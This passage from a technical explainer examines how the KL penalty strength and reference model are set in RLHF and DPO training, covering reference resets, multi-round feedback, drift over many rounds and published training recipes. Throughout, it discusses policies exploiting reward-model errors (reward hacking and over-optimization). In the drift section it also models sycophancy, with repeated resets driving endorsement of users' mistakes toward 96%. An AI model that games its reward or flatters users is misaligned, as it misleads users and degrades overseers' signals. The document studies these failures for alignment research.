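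Chen and colleagues simulated learning with simple bell curves and found that the on-policy learner also began to forget when the new target lay far from anything it already did. If more feedback leads a developer to train further from the starting model, on-policy training may protect the model's other abilities less when more of them are at risk.

### When feedback becomes broader

Feedback on new kinds of prompts reduces the need for the pull in a way that more chat comparisons cannot. Suppose the developer in the two-parameter example also collects comparisons of translations, and a single one measures v with a standard error of 1. With 100 translation comparisons the standard error falls to 0.1, and with 10,000 it falls to 0.01, regardless of the number of chat comparisons. The reward now penalises damage to translation directly, so the pull is no longer the only thing preventing it.

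Broader feedback protects only qualities that raters can judge. Reinforcement learning raised the published LLaMA model's win rate from 37.0% to 46.7% while its biographies became less accurate. If raters had compared biographies without checking the facts, they might have rewarded the same decline. Such feedback would let the reward model influence an ability without protecting it.

A developer can separate the two jobs by giving each its own coefficient:

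E[r − β KL(π‖π_ref)] on prompts with feedback − λ E[KL(π_ref‖π)] on other text

More comparisons of the same kind can justify a lower β, within the limits set by systematic error, but they give no reason to lower λ. They may even justify raising it, since a lower β lets the policy move further and puts more pressure on the shared parameters. Once reliable feedback covers a new kind of prompt, the developer can move those prompts from the second term to the first. The second term needs no human labels, so it can cover a much wider range of prompts than the comparisons do. InstructGPT's objective was an early version of this arrangement, but none of these experiments tested how the two coefficients should change as human feedback accumulates.

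A developer who has only one β must set it for both purposes. Broader feedback can justify lowering it, but it must stay high enough to preserve the abilities that still have no feedback. If translation is one of them, the minimum β needed to preserve it is the same after a million chat comparisons as after a thousand.

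## Is it better to move the reference model than to weaken the pull?

When feedback arrives in rounds, a developer can use the reference reset described in the first section instead of lowering β. The policy trained in each round becomes the reference model for the next, so the policy can move further from the original model each round while β stays the same.

In theory, moving the reference model is another way to weaken the pull toward the original model, and with rounds of equal size the pull weakens quickly, in proportion to 1/n. In practice, resetting the reference has sometimes produced much better policies than a fixed reference did at any β, for reasons that seem unrelated to the amount of feedback. Collecting new comparisons in each round also helps, but a developer can do that without moving the reference.

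### What resets do to the original pull

Let r₁ be the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by the exponential of that round's reward divided by β. After i rounds with resets, the policy is therefore

π_i ∝ π_ref exp( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_i) / β )

When the reward is the same in every round, the exponent after i rounds is i·r/β, which gives the single pull of strength β/i described in the first section. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, n grows in proportion to i, so resetting the reference model each round with a constant β makes the pull toward the original model fall as 1/n. That is faster than the 1/√n rule, which itself assumed that scarce data was the only source of error.

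A developer who wants to combine resets with the 1/√n rule has to raise the coefficient each round. The reciprocals of the coefficients add across rounds, so the coefficients would have to be β, 2.4β, 3.1β and 3.7β in the first four rounds, and about 20β by the hundredth.

The sum in the exponent has the form of sequential Bayesian updating, in which each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. When the reference is reset, every round contributes a new factor and the original prior fades, whereas with a fixed reference, more comparisons only improve the estimate of a single factor, exp(r/β).

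Whether the original model's influence should fade depends on what the rounds measure. If people judge accuracy in the first round and clarity in the second, multiplying the factors from the two rounds gives the reference distribution conditioned on passing both tests, which is a sensible target. But if people judge the same thing in every round, and prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the repeated rounds exaggerate that preference. At β = 1, one round multiplies the odds of A against B by 2.33, and five rounds multiply them by 69. A single round would justify that tilt only if people preferred A 98.6% of the time.

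Refitting the reward model on all the comparisons so far adds another distortion, because the first batch then influences the reward in every round and is counted again each time the reference moves.

### Same optimum, different policies

Resets are sometimes used to keep long training runs improving. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions, puzzles and instruction following, using programs to check the answers. They found that the KL penalty could come to dominate the objective as training went on, leaving the policy little room to improve. When test results worsened or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past updates.

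When the first run continued without a reset, its scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores on the validation tests kept improving. Most of the later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more sampled answers per prompt, so the effect of those resets alone is unclear. Even the first reset combined a new reference model with a fresh optimizer.

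If the only problem were that the penalty is too strong, lowering β would work as well as resetting the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They credit resets to a 2025 paper on training models to reason, in which Liu and others reset the reference when the reward stagnated, so that the penalty would not overwhelm the reward. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset the reference at fixed intervals, usually every 200 steps, and kept training well after the reward had levelled off.

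Their main task was summarising Reddit posts. A gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers fitted a smaller reward model to those labels and kept it fixed. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries.

| Model | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning, fixed reference (%) | Reinforcement learning with resets (%) | DPO, fixed reference (%) | DPO with resets (%) |
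|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

In reinforcement learning, resets greatly improved three of the four models but did not improve the largest Qwen model. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model overtook the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. The researchers tuned β separately for the two methods. For the smaller Pythia model, they searched between 0.03 and 0.08 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. The runs with resets therefore had a much stronger pull within each stage.

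They also tested the β/i equivalence directly on that model by comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five stages. At that point, the reward model's scores were similar, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. The schedule from the first section, which keeps the original reference and divides β by the stage number, did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

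Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, is large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters hardly alter the reward. The researchers measured this flatness by perturbing the parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. As the policy reached flatter regions, the reward model got better at predicting which of the policy's own answers the gold model would choose. The next stage starts in that region, where the reward model is more accurate, and its penalty keeps the policy nearby. A β/i schedule has the same nominal optimum, but its penalty holds the policy near the starting model instead.

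Some of their other results fit this account. Longer stages gave a higher gold score for the same divergence, but took many more training steps. However, the supporting theory treats answers as points in a continuous space, and text is not continuous. A reward model can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, which might happen if all raters mildly prefer answers that agree with them. The summarisation experiment could not have revealed such an error, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

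The advantage also did not carry over reliably to a second task. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. At 0.5 billion parameters, resets won 17.4% of comparisons with reference answers and a fixed penalty won 16.9%. The fixed penalty did better at the larger sizes, by 27.6% to 27.1% at 1.5 billion and 52.8% to 49.2% at 3 billion. Across three repetitions of the whole procedure at 1.5 billion, including fitting the reward model, resets averaged 30.6% and the fixed penalty 30.4%. Resets did better only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%.

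These runs stopped early, when the training win rate peaked, which may have cut short the long stages that resets seem to need. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, beat the fixed penalty in all of these comparisons. This supports the flatness explanation and suggests that moving the reference is an indirect way to get the benefit.

### Resetting the reference in DPO

DPO also has a reference model, and in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) moved it during training on a fixed set of comparisons. They call this trust-region DPO, after optimisation methods that search within a limited range of the current solution. In the "hard" version, the current policy replaces the reference at regular intervals. In the "soft" version, every step updates the reference's parameters to a weighted average of their previous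 values and the policy's parameters.

They do this because of the shape of the DPO loss. As the policy fits a pair of answers, the loss for that pair flattens out and its gradient shrinks. If the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer have begun to fall, as often happens in DPO, training can then do little to reverse the decline, and probability shifts to answers nobody compared. Moving the reference to the current policy resets the measured gap between the two answers to zero, which makes the gradient larger again.

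Resetting the reference model also removes the fixed target that β gives DPO. For a pair of responses that people split 70 to 30, that target is a difference in log-ratios of 0.85/β. After a reset, the policy has to reach this difference again relative to the new reference, so the total movement depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

The gains were large on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for answer length, for a version trained from the base model and for Meta's chat version.

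| Method | Reference | From the base model (%) | Chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| DPO | Soft updates | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO | Hard updates | 27.7 | 42.8 |
| IPO | Fixed | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| IPO | Soft updates | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| IPO | Hard updates | 28.1 | 42.6 |

The figures for the fixed reference come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced, so small differences between the two sets of runs could have affected the comparison. The hard updates came every 32 steps, and the soft updates gave the current policy a weight of 0.8, so both moving references followed the policy closely and pulled it only weakly toward the original model.

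Results on summarisation were less consistent. With hard updates, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model beat its DPO counterpart in 49.4% of comparisons and lost in 41.0%. With soft updates it won 40.0% and lost 47.8%, and at 12 billion parameters both versions lost slightly more often than they won. Ackermann and colleagues also found a small and inconsistent effect for DPO on the same task. They suggest that DPO gains less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

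Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and had GPT-4 score its answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Fixed and moving references gave similar scores when the policy stayed close to the starting model. Further away, policies with a fixed reference began to get worse, while those with a moving reference kept improving and reached a higher peak. The researchers conclude that lowering β is not enough to match a moving reference. They mention changing β during training as something to explore. In later experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a schedule of that kind came closest to matching resets.

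### What new comparisons add

None of the experiments so far collected new human judgements between resets. A reset alone doesn't change the reward model or, in DPO, the comparisons. If the reward model overrates an unfamiliar answer, it will still overrate it after the reference moves, and the policy will be freer to give that answer.

New comparisons of the current policy's answers target this error directly. Suppose a promising kind of answer makes up 0.1% of what the starting model writes. A thousand comparisons contain 2,000 answers, of which about two are of this kind. If the first round of training raises its share to 2%, the next thousand comparisons contain about 40. If these answers are bad, people have about 40 chances to show it, and the next reward model can correct the mistake. Another thousand comparisons from the starting model would add only about two.

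This process does not require a moving reference. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) collect comparisons in rounds and refit the reward on everything collected so far, but always measure the KL penalty from the original model. In one version of their method, each pair contains one answer from the current policy and one from a fixed policy, usually the starting model. The method has to estimate how the best penalised policy compares with that fixed policy. As the current policy gets closer to the best one, the pairs get closer to comparing those two policies directly.

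That version relies on a diverse initial dataset. Without one, Xiong and colleagues use the second policy to explore, choosing it so that its answers differ from the first policy's in the ways the existing data leave most uncertain. It can diverge only as far as the information gained justifies. Doing this exactly is impractical for language models, but developers approximate it by using checkpoints from different stages of training, varying the randomness of sampling, or taking the best of several answers.

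Xiong and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million public comparisons, collected about 1.4 million more during training, and kept the original ones in the mixture throughout.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes from one round to the next. In its version of multi-round DPO, the current policy writes every answer in a batch, and the penalty again refers to the original model. If the batch is large enough, training brings the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better everywhere. This makes the next batch more informative, which brings the policy closer still. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

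In theory, the multi-round method can need far fewer comparisons. If poor coverage multiplies the data requirement by C, a method that learns only from the starting model's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to get within ε of the target. For the multi-round method, the part of the requirement that depends on coverage is proportional to C log(1/ε). With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that part falls from around 100,000 comparisons to several thousand, ignoring constants. The first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons, so running many small rounds can't make up for a first batch that was too small to learn from. The proof also assumes a simple family of policies that includes the target, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

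Both papers warn against combining this with resets when the goal is the penalised optimum. Xiong and colleagues point out that taking the reference from the previous round limits each step, but in the end the method in effect maximises the reward without any penalty. Kim and colleagues make the same point with the formula above. As the rounds continue, the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring answer, and the preferences it implies become certainties even where people disagree. This objection doesn't apply to a developer who trusts the reward and wants to maximise it.

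### Where should each round begin?

A developer who keeps collecting comparisons also has to decide which model to train in each round. Wolf and colleagues compared three choices in their four-round experiment. The first went back to the original fine-tuned model each time, as Anthropic did in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The second continued from the latest policy, which also became the reference for the penalty. The third started from a model whose parameters lay between the last round's starting point and its result.

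The policy had 410 million parameters, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, and combined with a reward model fitted to all the comparisons so far, it gave the best gold score for a given divergence. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round the scores of policies trained from the original model stayed above zero even at large divergences. Accumulated feedback had made it safer to move further from the original model, although some over-optimization remained.

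Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. It over-optimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two. A policy that started from the original model each time, with comparisons combined in the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the policy's loss of variety during long training, which limited how much later rounds could improve it. Starting from an intermediate model helped on average, especially with a larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

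The penalty in this experiment was very weak, with β at 0.0001, so the policy moved much further in the first round than a cautious developer would allow. A stronger pull within each round, as in the runs of Ackermann and colleagues, might have prevented the early damage. Still, the experiment shows that keeping old comparisons made later reward models more accurate, while keeping old policies carried forward mistakes from earlier reward models that the corrected reward model could not undo. Starting again avoids carrying those mistakes forward, but each round then has to repeat the useful training as well.

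### Drift over many rounds

If the reference model is reset each round, small divergences can add up to a large one. When rewards are normally distributed, ten rounds of 1 nat each leave the policy 100 nats from the original model if every round has the same reward, and 10 nats if the rewards are unrelated. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference will see 1 nat per round in both cases and will not notice the difference.

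β no longer sets any limit on the total. The only limit left is the divergence of a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer, which for a 200-token answer whose tokens each had probability one half is 139 nats. Pass-or-fail rewards are less dangerous in this respect. Repeated resets then approach the reference model restricted to passing answers, which was only 1.6 nats away in the earlier example of a 20% success rate. This may be one reason why resets suit tasks that a program can check.

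Human biases can accumulate in the same way. In the earlier example of flattery, training at β = 1 with the original reference raises the rate of endorsing a user's mistake from 30% to 39%, however many rounds of comparisons people supply. If the reference is reset after each round, the rate reaches 49% after two rounds, 76% after five and 96% after ten, though each round moves the model by at most about 0.02 nats. New comparisons don't stop the drift, because the raters express the same mild preference in each round and training applies it again.

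Moving the reference also puts abilities that the comparisons don't cover at risk. If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, a reference that has already lost some skill at translation will pull the policy toward the weaker translations. Resets therefore give up whatever protection the original model provided against reward errors and forgetting, unless something else in the objective replaces it.

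### Keeping the original model as an anchor

A developer can move the reference without abandoning the original. Kim and colleagues suggest using the latest policy as the reference but subtracting from the reward a multiple of log(π_latest/π_ref), which represents what the policy has already learned. Writing β₀ for that multiple and rearranging the terms gives an objective with two penalties:

E[r] − β₀ KL(π‖π_ref) − (β − β₀) KL(π‖π_latest)

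If β₀ equals β, the second penalty disappears and the reference is the original model. If β₀ is zero, this is an ordinary reset. For values in between, the policy moves further in each round, but by a smaller amount each time. If the reward doesn't change, the policy converges to π_ref exp(r/β₀). In the flattery example with β = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the rate of endorsement settles at 49%.

When the reward changes between rounds, the influence of older rewards is multiplied by 1 − β₀/β each time, so the effect of an early mistake on the policy shrinks. Kim and colleagues treat β₀ as a setting to tune and report that subtracting this term makes training more stable. If Ackermann and colleagues are right about why resets work, the penalty toward the latest policy should also keep some of the benefit of resets, since it still holds training near the region the last round reached.

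β controls how far the policy can move in one round, before people have judged its new answers, while β₀ controls how far it can eventually move from the original model. If more feedback had made the reward trustworthy farther from that model, a developer would therefore lower β₀ rather than β.

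## What do developers tie the strength of the pull to in practice?

In published training recipes, developers mostly set β according to where the reward comes from. When it comes from human preferences, they usually keep a small constant pull. On tasks where a program can check the answers, many have removed the pull. Some recipes also change β during training, based on the number of steps, the model's success rate or its measured drift from the reference model. None of them ties β to n, the number of human comparisons.

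### Training without the pull

In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on training language models, Lambert reports that the first RLHF project on language models adjusted β during training, but developers later went back to a small fixed value. Open Instruct, a public training codebase, uses 0.05. But developers often use no KL penalty (β = 0) when training models to reason on problems with checkable answers. In one such run, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the reward rose over about a million attempts, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

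*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, covers both kinds of reward. For mathematics, code and science, the developers used GRPO without its KL term. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To keep the scores accurate, the developers used only problems with verified answers in the second stage of their curriculum. For science, a small set of expert-checked questions worked better than data of mixed quality.

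GLM-4.5 then went through a more general training stage that combined a reward model fitted to annotators' preferences with AI graders and fixed rules. The report gives no β for this stage, so it doesn't show whether the developers restored the pull once the reward became less certain.

Later recipes have dropped the penalty too. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it so the model would improve faster, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Kimi K2's training included creative writing and open-ended questions, where the model compared its own answers in pairs. So at least one developer has trained without the pull even when no program could verify the rewards.

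Removing the penalty can make training less stable. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0). *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse over a long run, but accuracy stayed well below that of the researchers' own method, which trains on varied prompt templates.

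### Is it because the reward is accurate?

Lambert's explanation is that checked answers are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This fits the pull's role as a guard against reward errors. It also suggests that the accuracy of the feedback matters more than the amount, because a program that compares an answer with the correct one doesn't become more reliable as it checks more problems.

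But the task changes along with the reward, and that could explain some of the difference. Pass-or-fail rewards produce many ties, so a policy can reach perfect success while staying close to the starting model, as in the earlier example of 1.6 nats. Developers also want reasoning models to find approaches that the starting model rarely tries, which is a reason to weaken the pull even if the reward has errors. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the reference model for a purely practical reason, because it and the policy together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

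A cleaner test would train the same model on the same mathematics problems twice, once with checked answers and once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of the solutions, and find the best β for each. If reward error determines how strong the pull should be, training with the reward model should need a stronger pull, and the difference should shrink as the reward model improves.

### Staying near the model that wrote the samples

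Many recipes without a reference model still restrain the policy relative to another model, the sampler. The sampler is a recent copy of the policy, and it writes the answers that reinforcement learning uses.

If training moves the policy far from the model that generated the answers, those answers no longer represent what the policy does, and updates based on them can make the policy worse.

The usual safeguard compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the sampler. Once the ratio passes a set limit, the algorithm stops pushing the ratio further. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) used limits of 0.80 and 1.28 when training models to answer questions by writing database queries.

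Such ratios can misrepresent how much probability has moved. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 10, although it moves less than 0.1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.90 to 0.75 moves 15%, yet the ratio of 0.83 is within the limits. Lambert describes a 2026 method, DPPO, that instead estimates how much probability has moved and ignores tokens where it has moved too much. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have related safeguards.

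Lambert attributes the change of focus to models that use tools over many turns. Their attempts take so long that the policy may change before one ends. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, training was stable when attempts had fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates this stabilising role in models trained from scratch, which have no pretrained abilities to protect. With a penalty of β = 0.04 pulling the model toward the sampler, GRPO learned from sparse rewards. Without the penalty, its errors increased during training.

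Keeping the policy near the sampler does little for the three purposes of the pull toward the pretrained model. The sampler moves with the policy, so the restraint works as if the reference were reset after every batch, and it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the pretrained model overall. Kimi K2's objective includes such a term, based on the log-ratio between the policy and its previous version. To prevent forgetting, Kimi K2's developers added a separate supervised loss on selected examples, much as the InstructGPT researchers had done with pretraining text.

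### Changing β during training

The oldest rule for changing β is a controller that holds the divergence at a target. An early version, in the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, doubled or halved β when the divergence moved too far from the target. Ziegler and colleagues later used a gentler version that takes about 35 steps to double β. Controllers have since become less common, and TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes one.

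A fixed target works like a fixed KL budget, so the controller raises β if more comparisons widen the gaps between the reward model's scores. A developer would have to raise the target to give the policy more freedom.

Kakkar and colleagues instead lowered β on a schedule, from 0.005 for the first 40 steps to 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, so that the policy would keep trying varied queries early in training. On a small Gemma 4 model, accuracy was 2.09 points higher than in a run with no penalty. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the run with the schedule was still learning after step 100. But they didn't test a constant penalty, so the gain may have come from having some pull early on and not from removing it later. The 6,601 training questions also stayed the same throughout.

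Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, change β in the opposite direction as training succeeds. They argue that when a model fails most problems in a batch, the reference model is a poor guide and the pull should be weak, and that when it succeeds, a stronger pull protects what it has learned. If a is the share of correct answers in the batch, their rule is

β = 0.02 × (tanh(a) + 1)/2

This gives 0.010 when every answer is wrong and about 0.018 when every answer is right.

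GRPO links the pull to the success rate even when β is constant. It divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which is √(a(1 − a)) for pass-or-fail rewards, where a is the group's success rate. Dividing the rewards by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the effective coefficient, relative to the original rewards, is β√(a(1 − a)). The table shows this coefficient for a batch in which every problem has the same success rate.

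| Success rate | Effective β, constant at 0.02 | β under EXPO's rule | Effective β under EXPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0060 | 0.0110 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0146 | 0.0073 |
| 90% | 0.0060 | 0.0172 | 0.0051 |
| 99% | 0.0020 | 0.0176 | 0.0017 |

The rule raises β as the model improves, but above a success rate of about 60% the effective pull still weakens.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with six sets of mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. The rule alone raised the average from 74.04% to 75.16%. All of that gain came from the AIME 2025 competition, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems. Scores fell on three of the other sets and stayed the same on two. The full method, which also favours problems of medium difficulty, reached 76.70%. Because the rule always keeps β below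 the baseline's 0.02, a constant β somewhat below 0.02 might have worked as well.

Neither rule carries over directly to human feedback. A program can check whether the model succeeded, but a reward model's score may rise either because the answers are improving or because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Choosing β for DPO

DPO developers also choose β mostly by trial. Two well-known models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, used 0.1. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tried smaller values on the models those projects had started from, using 64,000 GPT-4-labeled comparisons from the public collection UltraFeedback. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried several values with Llama 3 on the same collection. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

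| β | Mistral 7B (%) | Tulu 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | Not tested |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Output degenerated | Not tested |

Mistral and Llama did best at β = 0.01, but at that value Tulu 2 did worse than before DPO. A rule based on n alone would have given all three models the same β.

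The sweep also shows that a good fit to the comparisons is a poor guide to choosing β. Before DPO, Mistral gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of held-out pairs. This share rose to 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005, where the model's own answers were already worse. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker pull gave some tokens much more extreme probabilities, which they think makes the model unstable.

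Qu and colleagues propose adjusting β automatically. Let h again be the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected answers, here averaged over a batch. As βh grows, the DPO loss responds less and less to further changes, so their method holds βh near a target z. Once active, it multiplies β at each step by

exp(−η(βh − z))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. For a given h, β settles at z/h. With a target of 0.4, which they used in several runs, β is 0.01 when h is 40 and 0.005 when h is 80.

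If β is set to 0.4/h, DPO's usual target for a 70% preference, 0.85/β, is always about twice the current h, so the target moves away as the policy approaches it. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, as it does with a moving reference.

This rule comes closest to weakening the pull as feedback accumulates. In a single pass through the data, more comparisons mean more steps, which usually lead to a larger h and a smaller β. But a second pass through the same comparisons can lower β further without adding any evidence about what people want.

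On Llama 3, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 19.2% to 22.7%, while three schedules fixed in advance reached between 19.1% and 20.3%. GPT-4 both labelled the training comparisons and judged AlpacaEval 2, so the gain may partly reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. Qu and colleagues also trained on human comparisons from Anthropic, and their method again beat DPO with a constant β, though GPT-4 was still the judge. The starting value still mattered, since an initial β of 0.8 gave a win rate of only 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2, even though the controller later brought βh to a similar level.

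Developers who search for the best β each time they collect a new dataset may end up lowering it as n grows, even if they follow no rule linking the two. The sweeps above can't show whether this happens, because each kept the dataset the same. Repeating a sweep on 10,000, 100,000 and a million comparisons from the same group of people, and having humans judge the results, would directly measure whether the best β falls as n grows.
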